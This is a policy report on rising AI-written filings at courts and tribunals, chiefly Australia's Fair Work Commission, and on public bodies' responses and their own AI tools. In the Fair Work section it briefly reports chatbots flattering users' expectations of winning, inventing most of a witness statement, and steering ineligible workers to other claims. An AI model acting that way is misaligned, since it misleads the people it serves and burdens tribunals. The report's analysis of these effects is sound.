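1. AI could plausibly make requests to the service cheaper in a specific way, for example by writing a complaint that a person can submit online.
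2. Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fits. A rising graph was not enough.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Schmitz and colleagues considered 2,288 services and found 84 cases in 11 countries that met their criteria. Government officials blamed AI for rising demand in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of the cases, the cause was people using AI to produce text that they then submitted themselves. The researchers found no evidence yet of programs navigating government websites on their own at any scale.

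Of the cases in the dataset, 90% were classified as involving more complex or longer requests and 60% as involving more requests, with half showing both. In the federal courts, by contrast, the number of cases grew more than the work in each. The way cases entered the dataset may explain the difference. Officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a short online form, so services that use such forms may have received more AI-assisted requests without anyone noticing.

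The dataset probably misses many cases for this reason, but it may also include some that AI did not cause. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials' judgments may not be independent, since everyone has heard of ChatGPT, and a body with a growing backlog may find it easier to blame a new technology than its own procedures. For example, the dataset includes the Dutch objections to property valuations, which peaked in 2023. AI may have contributed to that peak, but the objections fell by more than half over the next two years while chatbots were improving, so AI cannot have been the main cause.

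Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the surges they chart began before ChatGPT. Complaints to British ombudsman schemes were also rising before then, so their recent increase is weak evidence of AI's effect. The US federal figures are stronger evidence because the self-represented share had been almost level for nearly two decades.

The German social courts, which hear disputes over pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits and charge claimants no court fees, report one of the largest increases. Some of these courts received 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed most of the rise to AI, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants have become more likely to challenge a refusal when a lot of money is at stake, because doing so is now easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often.

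The courts attributed the rise to AI based on their own judgement, and the figure covers only some courts. Even so, any court would struggle to absorb a rise of that size in a single year. If a court had been keeping up and its output stayed the same, its clearance rate would fall to about 65%, and within a year its backlog would equal more than six months of work. This estimate doesn't include the time it takes to read 4,000 pages.

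## How tribunals, courts and complaint bodies have responded to AI-written filings

Filings have grown steeply for about a year at the German social courts and for three years at Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The commission's president attributes most of its growth to AI.

Much of the growth is in claims from people who have lost their jobs. The Commission can decide an unfair dismissal claim and award compensation. A worker who says the employer had an unlawful reason, such as punishing a complaint about pay, can bring a general protections claim instead. The Commission can decide a general protections claim only if both sides agree. Otherwise it holds a conference to try to settle the dispute, and if that fails it issues a certificate that lets the worker go to court.

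| Year to June | Applications to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Typical year up to 2022–23 | 30,000–31,000 |
| 2023–24 | 40,190 |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 |
| 2025–26 | 53,000–54,000 (forecast) |

Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, made the forecast in a talk to Queensland lawyers covered in QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit*. The count to the end of April 2026 supports the forecast. It had reached 44,039, just 36 short of the previous full year's total, according to the Commission's *Change at the Commission* (2026). At that pace, the year would have ended at about 52,800.

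General protections claims have grown faster than unfair dismissal claims. In July to September 2025, unfair dismissal claims were 43% above their three-year average, while general protections claims over a dismissal were 57% above theirs. The latter rose 31% in half a year, from 1,790 in the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Apr–Jun 2025* to 2,351 in its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*.

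### Whether AI caused the growth

The Commission's managers first suspected a lingering effect of the pandemic on the labour market. *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note* (Hatcher, 2026), a statement from March 2026, gave the reasons for dropping that theory. Dismissal claims had stopped following the state of the labour market at about the time chatbots became popular, and staff were finding AI-generated language throughout the applications. In a speech the month before, Hatcher had called AI "the only reasonable inference", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

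The speech included an experiment in which Hatcher told ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and gave it a few basic facts. Dynamic Business reports that in under 10 minutes it produced an application ready to file and a largely invented witness statement, and suggested he might get A$15,000 to A$40,000.

The Commission then paid for a study of applicants. About 40% of those surveyed said they had used generative AI, and 77% of that group had used ChatGPT, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). Commission members, who hear the cases, thought they had seen AI use in 50% to 75% of cases in the six months to March 2026. Staff who run the settlement conferences said some applicants came back from a break sounding more professional and holding a different position, apparently because they had consulted a chatbot.

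The study identified three ways in which AI adds claims. Chatbots direct people who do not qualify to claim unfair dismissal towards general protections claims, which have no minimum length of service. They remove the effort that used to make some people give up. They also tend to agree with their users, who then expect to win. The first fits well with the faster growth in general protections claims, which a labour-market explanation would not obviously predict.

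The survey figure allows a rough check on the president's conclusion. Annual applications have risen by about 22,500 since 2022–23, which is 42% of the 2025–26 total. If 40% of all applicants used AI, it could explain nearly all of the growth only if hardly any of them would have applied without it, which is not believable. For AI to explain just over half of the growth, about half of its users must be people who would not otherwise have applied. If the true rate of use is 60%, the necessary share falls to about a third. That is plausible, so the March statement's word "principally" is defensible, but "the only reasonable inference" is too strong.

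The timing is the weakest part of the case that AI explains the growth. About two-fifths of it came in 2023–24, when ChatGPT was new and very few American federal complaints showed signs of AI writing, so something else probably contributed. AI is a better explanation for the growth since mid-2024, when chatbots were much more widely used.

### A shrinking budget

The Commission's funding is falling even though its applications have risen by 70%, because the Australian government is cutting the budgets of its service agencies across the board. Hatcher told the Queensland lawyers that funding was about A$111 million in 2024–25, fell by about A$2 million in 2025–26 and would fall again the following year. It would not return to its 2024–25 level until 2028–29. Costs are still rising, so by 2027–28 the gap between planned spending and funding would be about A$15 million, and the Commission has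 to cut its spending by about 11%.

The Commission's funding per application fell from about A$2,500 in 2024–25 to about A$2,000 in 2025–26. This slightly overstates the squeeze on dismissal claims, since the same budget pays for setting minimum wages and approving workplace agreements, which do not grow with the number of dismissals. But the cut shows a weakness in the Commission's funding, which does not respond to its caseload at all, whereas American unemployment offices receive federal grants that rise with claims.

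Australia's Fair Work Commission (FWC) coped well for two years. In 2024–25 it finished just over 43,000 cases, half of them within five weeks, according to Australian Mining Review's *AREEA calls for FWC reform amid surge in workplace claims*. Its clearance rate was about 98% in a record year.

On 27 March 2026, the Commission's general manager, Murray Furlong, told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations by email that staff were processing 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. The email appears in the department's *FOI documents for release*. At the end of January, members had 1,215 (45%) more cases in hand than a year earlier, and staff had 1,473 (55%) more.

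Those percentages imply a total of about 8,100 cases in hand, up from about 5,400. The increase equals roughly 5% of a year's applications, so the clearance rate over that year was about 95%, or slightly lower if the number of unallocated cases had also increased. The total was still less than two months' worth of applications. The Commission had therefore absorbed most of the surge by deciding more cases with less money, a better record than that of most of the American agencies. But applications were still rising by about a fifth a year.

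### New procedures

Hatcher announced the first changes in November 2025, when he called the growth in workload "unsustainable", according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup*. The changes covered general protections claims over dismissal. New forms make both sides set out their case in more detail. A member reviews late claims first and can dismiss them without involving the employer.

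Parties used to open conferences with statements about who was right. Now the person running the conference reads the file beforehand, then asks each side what it wants and whether it will make an offer. If one side does not want to settle, the conference ends. Hatcher warned the lawyers that anyone who pretended to be reluctant to settle as a bargaining tactic might be disconnected 30 seconds later.

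Asking for more detail is an old way to discourage weak claims because it makes people put in effort, but chatbots now do that work for them. Hatcher acknowledged this, saying that a cynic would expect AI to cope with the new form. The shorter conference is more promising because it saves time on every case, however the applicant wrote the claim.

Commission staff have piloted two other methods. In one, a team phones or writes to the parties within 14 days, often before the employer has replied, to explain what a general protections claim involves and try to settle the matter informally. The Commission extended this pilot to September 2026. In the other, staff conciliators used the new style of conference for eight weeks. The Commission's managers called the early results of both encouraging but gave no figures for how many cases settled or how much time staff saved.

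The rest of the redesign covers software and buildings. By May 2026, about 73% of dismissal applications came through an online portal the Commission opened in 2025. The Commission planned to raise that share to nearly 99% by withdrawing the paper forms, because staff can process online applications faster. The unfair dismissal process moved online in October (McNamara, 2026, *AI, admin, and accessibility*). A portal saves work on each application, but it may also bring in more of them by making it easier to apply, as Boston's app did for city services.

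Changes on this scale also use up capacity at first. The Commission will run two case-management systems for some years while it moves each type of case to the new one. A document search tool launched in February 2026 had so many faults that managers had to assign extra people to fix it. The savings will come partly from a smaller Melbourne office, whose lease ends in December 2027, and partly from not replacing some staff who leave. The Commission is trying to decide more cases with fewer staff, so it needs the new procedures to work.

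### A law in 27 days

The Australian Parliament acted much faster than the legislatures in the earlier surges. The government introduced a bill to change the Commission's procedures on 3 June 2026, and Parliament passed it on 30 June, according to Ai Group's *Amendments to the Fair Work Act* (2026). The changes took effect from 7 July, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms* (2026).

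The bill also dealt with other workplace matters, but four of its measures, described by Shannon and Rothfield (2026), in *Drowning in dismissal claims*, were meant to reduce the Commission's work:

- An applicant now only has to allege a dismissal for the Commission to hold a conference. Before, if the employer said that there had been no dismissal, a member had to hear evidence and rule on that question first.
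- Senior staff who run a conference can issue the certificate that lets a dispute go to court. They used to write a report for a member, who then decided whether to issue it.
- Members can decide an unfair dismissal case on the documents alone, without a hearing, if both sides agree.
- A panel of members can stop a person who has brought a hopeless or vexatious claim from bringing more of the same kind without permission.

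The first measure reverses the effect of a 2020 court ruling, which the Commission had applied to its procedures since June 2023. In the two and a half years to December 2025, members decided about 1,400 preliminary disputes over whether the applicant had been dismissed. These were only about 1% of all applications, but each could need a hearing and a written decision, so they took up much more than 1% of members' time. Furlong told a Senate committee that abolishing them would make the tribunal considerably more efficient, and he is probably right. Some disputes will remain, because an employer can still argue in court that nobody was dismissed.

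AI did not cause that extra work. Furlong's May 2026 statement attributes it to the court ruling and lists it separately from the rise in applications. Parliament could have removed the extra work up to three years earlier.

The new power to restrict vexatious applicants will probably do little about AI-written claims. It covers people who apply repeatedly, so it has no effect on large numbers of people who each apply once. Most of the AI-style complaints in Cohen-Sasson's American sample came from people with no earlier lawsuit in that sample.

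Parliament could act within a month partly because the bill created no judicial posts for the parties to fight over and, unlike the Dutch law on valuation firms, did not cut anyone's income. Reorganising procedure is quick when only people who bring hopeless claims lose out, but giving the Commission more money would have been harder.

### The disclosure rules

The Commission published draft rules on the use of AI on 24 March 2026 and took comments until 10 April. It issued the final version on 24 August, and the rules have applied since 20 October, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). A person who uses generative AI to prepare a document must now do three things:

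1. State in the document that they used AI, and how.
2. Check that everything in it is correct and relevant, including that every case and law it cites exists and supports the argument, and state that they have done so.
3. If it is a witness statement, confirm that it rests on the witness's own knowledge and reflects their own words.

A person has to do the checking, and having one AI tool approve another's work is not enough. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar does not count as AI use under the rules. If someone breaks the rules, the Commission may give the document less weight or ignore it, order them to pay costs, or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false information is already a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). A person who uses AI and follows the rules is not disadvantaged.

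Lawyers, paid agents and other professional representatives must also link to every court decision they cite. The draft had raised the possibility of requiring this of everyone, but the final rules exempt people without representatives, who Hatcher explained might find it difficult. The exemption is considerate, but a link is the quickest way for an official to check that a case exists, and the people exempted have no training in checking this themselves.

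The rules may improve the documents without reducing their number. Hall & Wilcox object that the rules apply only once someone has decided to claim, while the Commission's own study found that AI has most influence before that, when people are deciding whether to claim. Ticking a box and confirming that one has checked a document takes a careless applicant a few minutes and a conscientious one perhaps several hours. Wolters Kluwer, in *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), expects the rules to help reduce the workload. The threat of costs could do that by deterring applicants, but it may also deter people with good claims, as the British tribunal fees did.

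The study suggested stronger measures for later, including a stricter eligibility check before people can apply and a chatbot run by the Commission. The eligibility check would come at the right time, but telling a worker with three months' service that they cannot claim unfair dismissal might send them straight to a general protections claim, as commercial chatbots already do.

The disclosure boxes will also give the Commission a count of AI use in every type of case, reported by the applicants themselves, which no court or tribunal described earlier has had. Some applicants will not admit to using AI. If far fewer than 40% tick the box, either use has fallen, which is unlikely, or many applicants are ignoring the rules.

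The rules have been in force for less than seven weeks, so any effect on the number of claims could not be visible yet. The first full quarter under them will be January to March 2027. The online unfair dismissal process began within days of the rules, so it will be hard to separate their effects.

| Date | Fair Work Commission |
|---|---|
| 1. Workload leaves its earlier range | Year from July 2023 |
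| 2. The body says so publicly | November 2025 |
| 3. Legislature acts | June 2026 (procedures) |
| 4. New capacity at work | |
| 5. Backlog back to its starting level | |

The new law has been in force since July 2026, but there is no evidence yet that it has helped the Commission decide more cases. If it does help, capacity will have lagged demand by three years. More than two of those years passed before the president's November statement, although the annual totals already showed a jump of about 30% in 2023–24. If the Commission had investigated that jump at once, it could have had its new forms and conferences in place before the larger rise of 2025.

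### Employment tribunals in Britain

British employment tribunals hear much the same kinds of dispute, and claims to them were also rising in 2025 and 2026. The Supreme Court's 2017 ruling made it hard to respond by charging a fee, although it did not forbid fees altogether.

The effect of AI will be harder to isolate in Britain than in Australia, because the law on dismissal is changing at the same time. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the period of employment needed for most unfair dismissal claims from two years to six months, starting in January 2027. It also lengthens the time limit for bringing a claim from three months to six. The shorter qualifying period more than reverses the 2012 increase, which had helped keep claims down.

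None of this can explain growth in unfair dismissal claims before the new qualifying period begins. But after January, more workers will be able to claim, whether or not they use a chatbot. Claims for unpaid wages would be a better measure of AI's effect because they have never required a minimum period of employment, although the longer time limit also applies to them.

If ministers rely on hiring, the delay may be almost two years, as it was after the fees ended. A second delay that long would be much harder to excuse, because ministers had no warning the first time, but they wrote this law and have known since 2025 that it would bring in more claims.

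### Rules set by judges

Courts began regulating AI-written documents before tribunals did, mostly because of fake citations. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required everyone appearing in his court, including people without lawyers, to certify either that no AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. Canada's Federal Court introduced a declaration of AI use in December 2023, nearly three years before the Fair Work Commission did.

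Four Australian courts followed with rules on AI use between April and June 2026, beginning with the Federal Court of Australia. Hall & Wilcox note that the rules share two concerns, that people should not put confidential material into public chatbots and that whoever files a document is responsible for checking it. Such rules require almost no resources to introduce, which helps explain why several courts could do so within three months.

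The certificates that Starr and other judges required do not limit how many suits people file or how long those suits are. American judges can order a person who repeatedly files without merit to ask permission before filing again, but each order takes a judge time to write and applies to one person. Self-represented filings in the US federal courts kept rising through 2025, although the certificates applied in too few courtrooms for this to be a fair test of their effect.

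### What other public bodies have done

Few tribunals have a formal programme of reform. Schmitz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 84 services under strain from AI-assisted requests and found some response in 56% of cases. The other 37 or so services had apparently done nothing, though some may have changed their internal methods without announcing it.

The most common response, in 25% of cases, was to use AI to help process the requests. In 17% the body added friction, making requests harder or more expensive to submit. In 15% it made small changes to the service, such as a new form. These figures measure how often bodies tried each remedy, not how well it worked. The Fair Work Commission has done all three. Its disclosure rules and longer forms count as friction, although their stated purpose is accuracy.

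The official in charge can add friction or redesign the process, but hiring usually depends on someone else's budget. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about European Union institutions, is an exception. The office's response to a 54% rise in complaints included new staff. A few recruits can make a visible difference in a small office, but would not in a tribunal with 50,000 cases a year.

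Governments have a reason to make information requests harder to file, because an official may spend many hours finding and reviewing documents for a request that a chatbot wrote in seconds. In September 2025 the Australian government proposed a bill that would allow application fees for these requests, which had been free to lodge since 2010, and let agencies refuse any that would take more than 40 hours to process. People asking for their own personal information would not pay.

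The proposed fee and 40-hour limit would have very different effects. A small fee hardly matters to a company or a newspaper, but it discourages curious members of the public, and it discourages someone sending one careful request as much as someone sending one of fifty. The 40-hour limit targets the work a request causes, regardless of who sent it or how they wrote it. A fee would do more to reduce large numbers of small requests, which the limit does not address.

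Britain already limits the work that an information request can impose on a public body. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600 for central government or £450 for most others, and it can refuse vexatious requests. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, has issued guidance on AI-written requests, but the Act leaves it little room to tell public bodies to reject requests for being AI-written. A request is valid if it is in writing, describes the information and gives a name and address for the reply. Public bodies therefore have to read each AI-written request and judge it by the work it involves.

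## Public bodies that use AI to process cases

Schmitz and colleagues found that the services straining under AI-written requests most often responded by using AI themselves. A disability examiner needs two years of training, and a new federal judgeship needs an Act of Congress. Software needs neither, but somebody first has to fund, buy, test and install it, and it adds capacity only if officials finish more cases with it.

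### The steps in a case

At intake, staff record who is involved and what they want. Someone then sorts the case by type or urgency and passes it to an official, who reads and summarises the file, hears the parties if the law requires it, decides, and writes the decision. Ordinary software has helped with intake for years. AI that can read prose can also sort cases, summarise files and draft decisions. An official still has to judge whether witnesses are truthful and take responsibility for the decision.

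In Germany, a court computer can issue a payment order at a creditor's request, with no human involved and without checking whether the debt exists. The local courts in Hesse recorded 614,987 such matters in 2025, up 43% from 2023 (Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz, 2026). The procedure is tolerable because a debtor can stop the order by objecting, without giving reasons, and the creditor then has to sue in the normal way.

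Speeding up one step of a case raises output by less than the speedup of that step, because the other steps take as long as before. Suppose an official spends ten hours on a case, with one hour on intake, three on reading, two on writing, and four on hearing the parties and deciding. A tool that halves the reading time raises output by only 18%. If it halves both reading and writing time, output rises by a third. The imaginary office described earlier, which decided 1,050 cases a month and received 1,400, would then decide as many cases as it received, and its backlog would stay the same size. If the official needs an extra hour per case to check the tool's work, output reaches only about 1,235 cases a month.

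AI helps most when it speeds up the step that delays cases most. After Social Security hired judges in 2016 without enough decision writers, about 75,000 decided cases were waiting to be written up, and a good drafting tool would have helped a lot. Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build one for unemployment appeals. It drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and the referee who heard the appeal checks the draft. The same tool would help much less in an office where people mainly wait for a hearing date.

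### OLGA and the diesel appeals

The best-documented court tool is OLGA, which IBM built with judges at the higher regional court in Stuttgart to handle appeals from diesel car owners. In 2023 the court had more than 13,000 of these pending, and hundreds more arrived each month. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, by Spoenle, the judge responsible for the project, describes how OLGA works.

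For each appeal, OLGA reads the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, which often exceed 180 pages. It extracts details that the judges chose in advance, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. It then groups similar appeals, so a judge can deal with them in batches or schedule all of one law firm's cases for the same day. Judges can see where in the file each detail came from. If OLGA finds contradictory details, the judge decides how to classify the case.

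OLGA also fills in templates for orders that reject hopeless appeals without a hearing. This function was the most likely to save judges' time, but two court rulings in 2023 delayed it. The EU's Court of Justice and then Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that carmakers could owe buyers 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if they had not intended to deceive them. Judges now needed to know what each car was still worth and how much use the owner had got from it. If someone paid €30,000, got €18,000 of use from the car and could still sell it for €13,000, no loss remained and the appeal would fail. The project team therefore connected OLGA to a commercial database of car values, and in 2024 each panel tested the new procedure on up to 100 cases. The court later extended it to all pending cases.

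By autumn 2025 fewer than 5,000 of more than 28,000 appeals remained. Nobody has published measurements of the time OLGA saved, so its contribution is unknown. In Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), the state's justice ministry called OLGA a success based on the estimates of the judges themselves, who thought the existing staff would need many years to clear the files without it. They may be right, but the court also had four panels that handled only diesel appeals, the 2023 rulings had settled the main legal question, and new diesel cases dried up in 2025. OLGA's effect could be tested by comparing Stuttgart with a higher regional court that cleared its diesel appeals without it.

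The ministry's later report, *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), concludes that specialised tools like OLGA need less training data and make fewer mistakes than general ones. But OLGA's specialisation limits its use for handling AI-written filings. It works because thousands of appeals raise the same few questions about similar cars, while the complaints people write with chatbots about dismissals, benefits or landlords have little in common except their style.

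### Frauke and the flight cases

Frankfurt's local court started a project to speed up the writing of judgments in its flight-delay suits. A prototype called Frauke was ready in 2022. The judge first chose the type of case, such as a bad-weather delay, and whether the passenger won or lost. Frauke then took the flight details from the complaint and drafted the facts and reasons from standard text, all of which the judge could edit. The state governments of Hesse and Brandenburg later announced that they intended to use Frauke (Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg, *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“*, 2023).

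Frauke never got beyond the prototype, and an April 2026 overview of court technology by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts lists the project as finished (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). Hesse has since joined a project led by Lower Saxony, still in testing, to summarise and compare the arguments in mass suits. Brandenburg spent about €140,000 building its own tool for flight cases, KAI, which combines a database of decisions with a chatbot (Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg, *KI entlastet die Brandenburger Justiz*). A Bavarian court is testing a tool that drafts judgments in flight cases.

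Cologne's local court had about 37,300 flight cases in 2023, according to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen. The court uses a much simpler program without AI every day. The program searches each complaint for signs that it concerns a flight, then copies the parties' names and addresses into the court's system. This saves clerks some typing but does not change the judge's work.

Without Frauke, Hesse's local courts finished 79,291 ordinary civil suits in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, even as new suits rose from 70,389 to 76,891. Their clearance rate rose from 94% to 103%. These figures cover every kind of civil suit, and the courts may simply have closed many easy cases, but they suggest that an improvement after a tool is introduced may not be due to the tool. Two Hessian courts also spent about a year testing software that automated repetitive clerical steps. The state decided not to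 extend it because the gains were marginal.

### Two government offices in Brazil

The most detailed figures on AI and processing times come from Brazil's Federal District. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, describes two small offices that gave their staff a 20-hour course in using the free versions of commercial chatbots. Staff loaded the relevant laws into a custom chatbot and asked it questions without naming anyone involved in a case. They used its answers to draft documents, which a person had to review before they went out.

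| | Health department office, 2023 | 2024, with AI | Economic development office, 2024 | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average processing time (days) | 17.9 | 14.7 | 34 | 17 |
| Cases processed | 1,752 | 1,581 | 256 | 336 |

The health department's office, which handles staff discipline, took 18% less time per case but processed 10% fewer cases. Gomes calculates that the time saved was enough for 352 more cases, but this counts every day a case spends in the office as a day of work, and most cases spend much of that time waiting. An office with fewer cases coming in will usually finish each one sooner, whether or not it uses a chatbot. Based on the number of cases and the time each took, the office had about 86 open cases on an average day in 2023 and about 63 in 2024.

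The dates are a problem too, because the government's training school approved the course on 22 July 2024. More than half of the "AI year" had passed before staff could have taken it, although they may have been using chatbots informally. Some of the improvements are also too large for faster writing to explain. The average time for one type of case fell from 17.8 days to 0.8, which looks more like the result of a change in how the office moved files.

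The results from the economic development office are more convincing because it processed 31% more cases in half the time. Its output of technical reports also rose from 66 to 122. But there was no comparison group, and Gomes designed the method, taught the course and held a management role in both offices. The paper acknowledges these limits, and also that new leadership and reorganised workflows came in at the same time as the chatbots. The results from the two offices are a reason to run a trial in which similar offices start using the tools at different, randomly chosen dates.

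Gomes argues that lack of training limits the use of AI more than the technology does. A 2024 UNESCO survey of 563 people working in justice systems in 96 countries is consistent with this. It found that 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their institution. Respondents chose to take part, so the 44% may be too high for the whole profession. Either way, unofficial use by individual judges and officials has far outpaced the official projects.

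### Uneven adoption in the United States

US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Five large agencies accounted for over half of them. Large agencies reported 211 uses on average, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies 5. Nearly 60% of the projects whose stage was reported were in the pilot stage or earlier.

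Social Security reported 17 AI uses that support services or benefits processing, 52% of its list, which implies about 33 uses in total. The Department of Veterans Affairs had roughly 370. Social Security has long queues and has lost judges and examiners, so one would expect it to be among the most eager adopters. The counts are a crude measure of adoption, since some agencies list the same tool several times, and one tool that every examiner uses could matter more than a hundred experiments.

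The inventories also omit results, so they do not show whether any of these tools has helped its agency as much as error-correction software helped the IRS in 2022.

### How long adoption takes

German courts have published enough dates to compare the introduction of software with hiring.

| Tool | First trial | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Baden-Württemberg | 2018 | 2022 |
| OLGA | 2022 | By 2023; full functions after tests in 2024 |
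| Frauke | 2022 | Never |
| Codefy, which organises case files, Baden-Württemberg | By 2022 | Never; merged into another project in 2024 |
| JANO, which removes names from judgments | Early 2024 | December 2025 |

OLGA took about six months to go from idea to first working version. Most of the other systems took two to four years or never reached routine use, which is no faster than recruiting judges for the British employment tribunals or training an American disability examiner. JANO was due to be in use across the state in 2024, but its developers rebuilt part of it after language models improved. Agencies risk installing a system that is already out of date, but if they wait for a better model, they will always have a reason to keep waiting.

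In Codefy's pilot, two judges who filled in a questionnaire gave its functions the top two school grades, and the ministry planned to use it in every court. In autumn 2024 the ministry moved the work into a larger project, StruKI, which is meant to summarise court files of all kinds. The German parliament's budget committee had released €9 million for StruKI in October 2023. In April 2026, 30 months later, the project had finished two feasibility studies but was still in development. Those 30 months are longer than the whole capacity lag after the British tribunal fees ended.

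The court presidents list more than 60 projects, of which only about a quarter were in routine use anywhere. Several of the ones in use handle dictation, translation or the removal of names, which helps a court but doesn't get its cases decided any sooner.

Brookings describes similar delays at American agencies. The federal budget calendar requires them to plan 18 months ahead, and AI may have changed completely by then. Approval to survey users or collect feedback can take another six to nine months. Contractors worked on 72% of the fully deployed tools whose developer is known, so agencies need staff who can supervise contractors. But the government has advertised only about 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. An agency that buys software to avoid a hiring delay can therefore still end up waiting to hire people with AI expertise.

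Once a software tool works, other offices can copy it, which they can't do with staff. Germany's states have agreed to share what they develop with federal money without charge. The Brazilian offices avoided most of the wait because free chatbots needed no tender. Their staff had to remove names before every query, which is practical in an office with a few hundred cases a year but much harder in one with a million.

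### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. They had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

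The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 31,000 others, and 44% of those were wrong. A cursory check by a person is a weak safeguard once the system has labeled a case as fraud, and the German court presidents also warn that people tend to accept a machine's answer.

The agency had automated fraud findings to save work. It stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, but then spent years reopening tens of thousands of cases by hand and refunding about $21 million. Victims sued in 2015, and their case reached Michigan's Supreme Court twice. The court ruled in 2022 that they could claim damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

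As a rough rule, a tool that decides cases wastes time overall if the extra appeals it causes take more time to handle than the tool saves. For example, if it saves one hour per case and an appeal takes ten hours, it wastes time once it causes extra appeals in more than 10% of cases. Many people never appeal a wrong decision, which makes a bad tool look efficient while they live with the consequences.

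### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began on a large scale in 2016, used even simpler technology. The welfare agency divided people's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, the formula gave them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. The scheme therefore calculated a debt they did not owe.

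Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 income discrepancies a year with employers. Under the scheme, the agency sent as many as 20,000 notices a week and expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. This moved the checking to people who had far fewer means of doing it, without making it faster.

Members of the appeals tribunal began overturning these debts in 2017. The government did not appeal, so no court gave a ruling that would have bound the agency in other cases, and the agency kept sending notices. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The scheme had run for about three years and claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action. A royal commission reported in 2023, and in September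 2025, nine years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### Rules on automated decisions

EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects made solely by a machine, unless a law authorises it with safeguards. Germany's constitution goes further for courts by giving judicial power to judges. In 2025 Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry said it was not pursuing any tools that propose decisions. It saw more to gain from using AI to prepare files, a task that takes judges a long time, while leaving the rulings to them.

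The EU's AI Act, as the court presidents explain, regulates systems that infer how to produce an output and excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would fall outside the Act, although data protection law would still apply. The Act's definition makes sense for a law about machine learning, but simple formulas can also cause errors in large numbers of cases.

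In the United States, the budget office requires extra checks on "high-impact" uses of AI, including testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies counted 445 such uses in 2025, and more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings. The definition also narrowed that year, from tools that significantly influence an outcome to tools that are the principal basis for one. Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempts tools whose output is not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, still counts such tools as high-impact. Under Immigration and Customs Enforcement's reading, a program that drafts refusals for an official to sign could be exempt from the checks, even if the official signs nearly all of them unchanged.

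## The delays and the remedies compared

Public bodies have rarely added capacity quickly, whether through software or hiring. Delays in earlier surges ranged from about a month to more than two decades.

### How long each delay lasted

For bodies that rationed instead of adding capacity, the third column below gives the time from the start of the surge until the rationing took effect. "Over" means that the delay had not ended by the last date on record. The table omits the American prison litigation law because it is unclear when the rise in suits before it began.

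| Episode | Cause | Capacity lag | Recovery time | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal district courts | Mass litigation, immigration cases | Over 21 years | Over 21 years | Deciding |
| Debt-collection suits, US state courts | Cheap bulk filing | None added; proof rules after 16 years | Unknown | Deciding |
| German diesel suits | Emissions scandal, template suits | 3 years (extra panel); 6 (lead cases) | Over 7 years | Deciding |
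| British employment tribunals | End of fees | Almost 2 years | Over 2½ years | Hiring |
| Fair Work Commission | AI, probably with other causes | Over 3 years | Over 3 years | Noticing |
| Social Security hearings | Ageing, recession | 5 years | 15 years, to the 2007 level | Deciding, later hiring |
| Veterans' disability claims | More veterans, harder claims | 4 years | 6 years | Deciding |
| US unemployment insurance | Pandemic | Under 4 months | Over 3 years | Hiring and training |
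| Universal Credit | Pandemic | About a month | 6 years, for the error rate | None stood out |
| IRS returns, letters and calls | Pandemic, new tax credits | 34 months | Over 5 years, for letters | Hiring |
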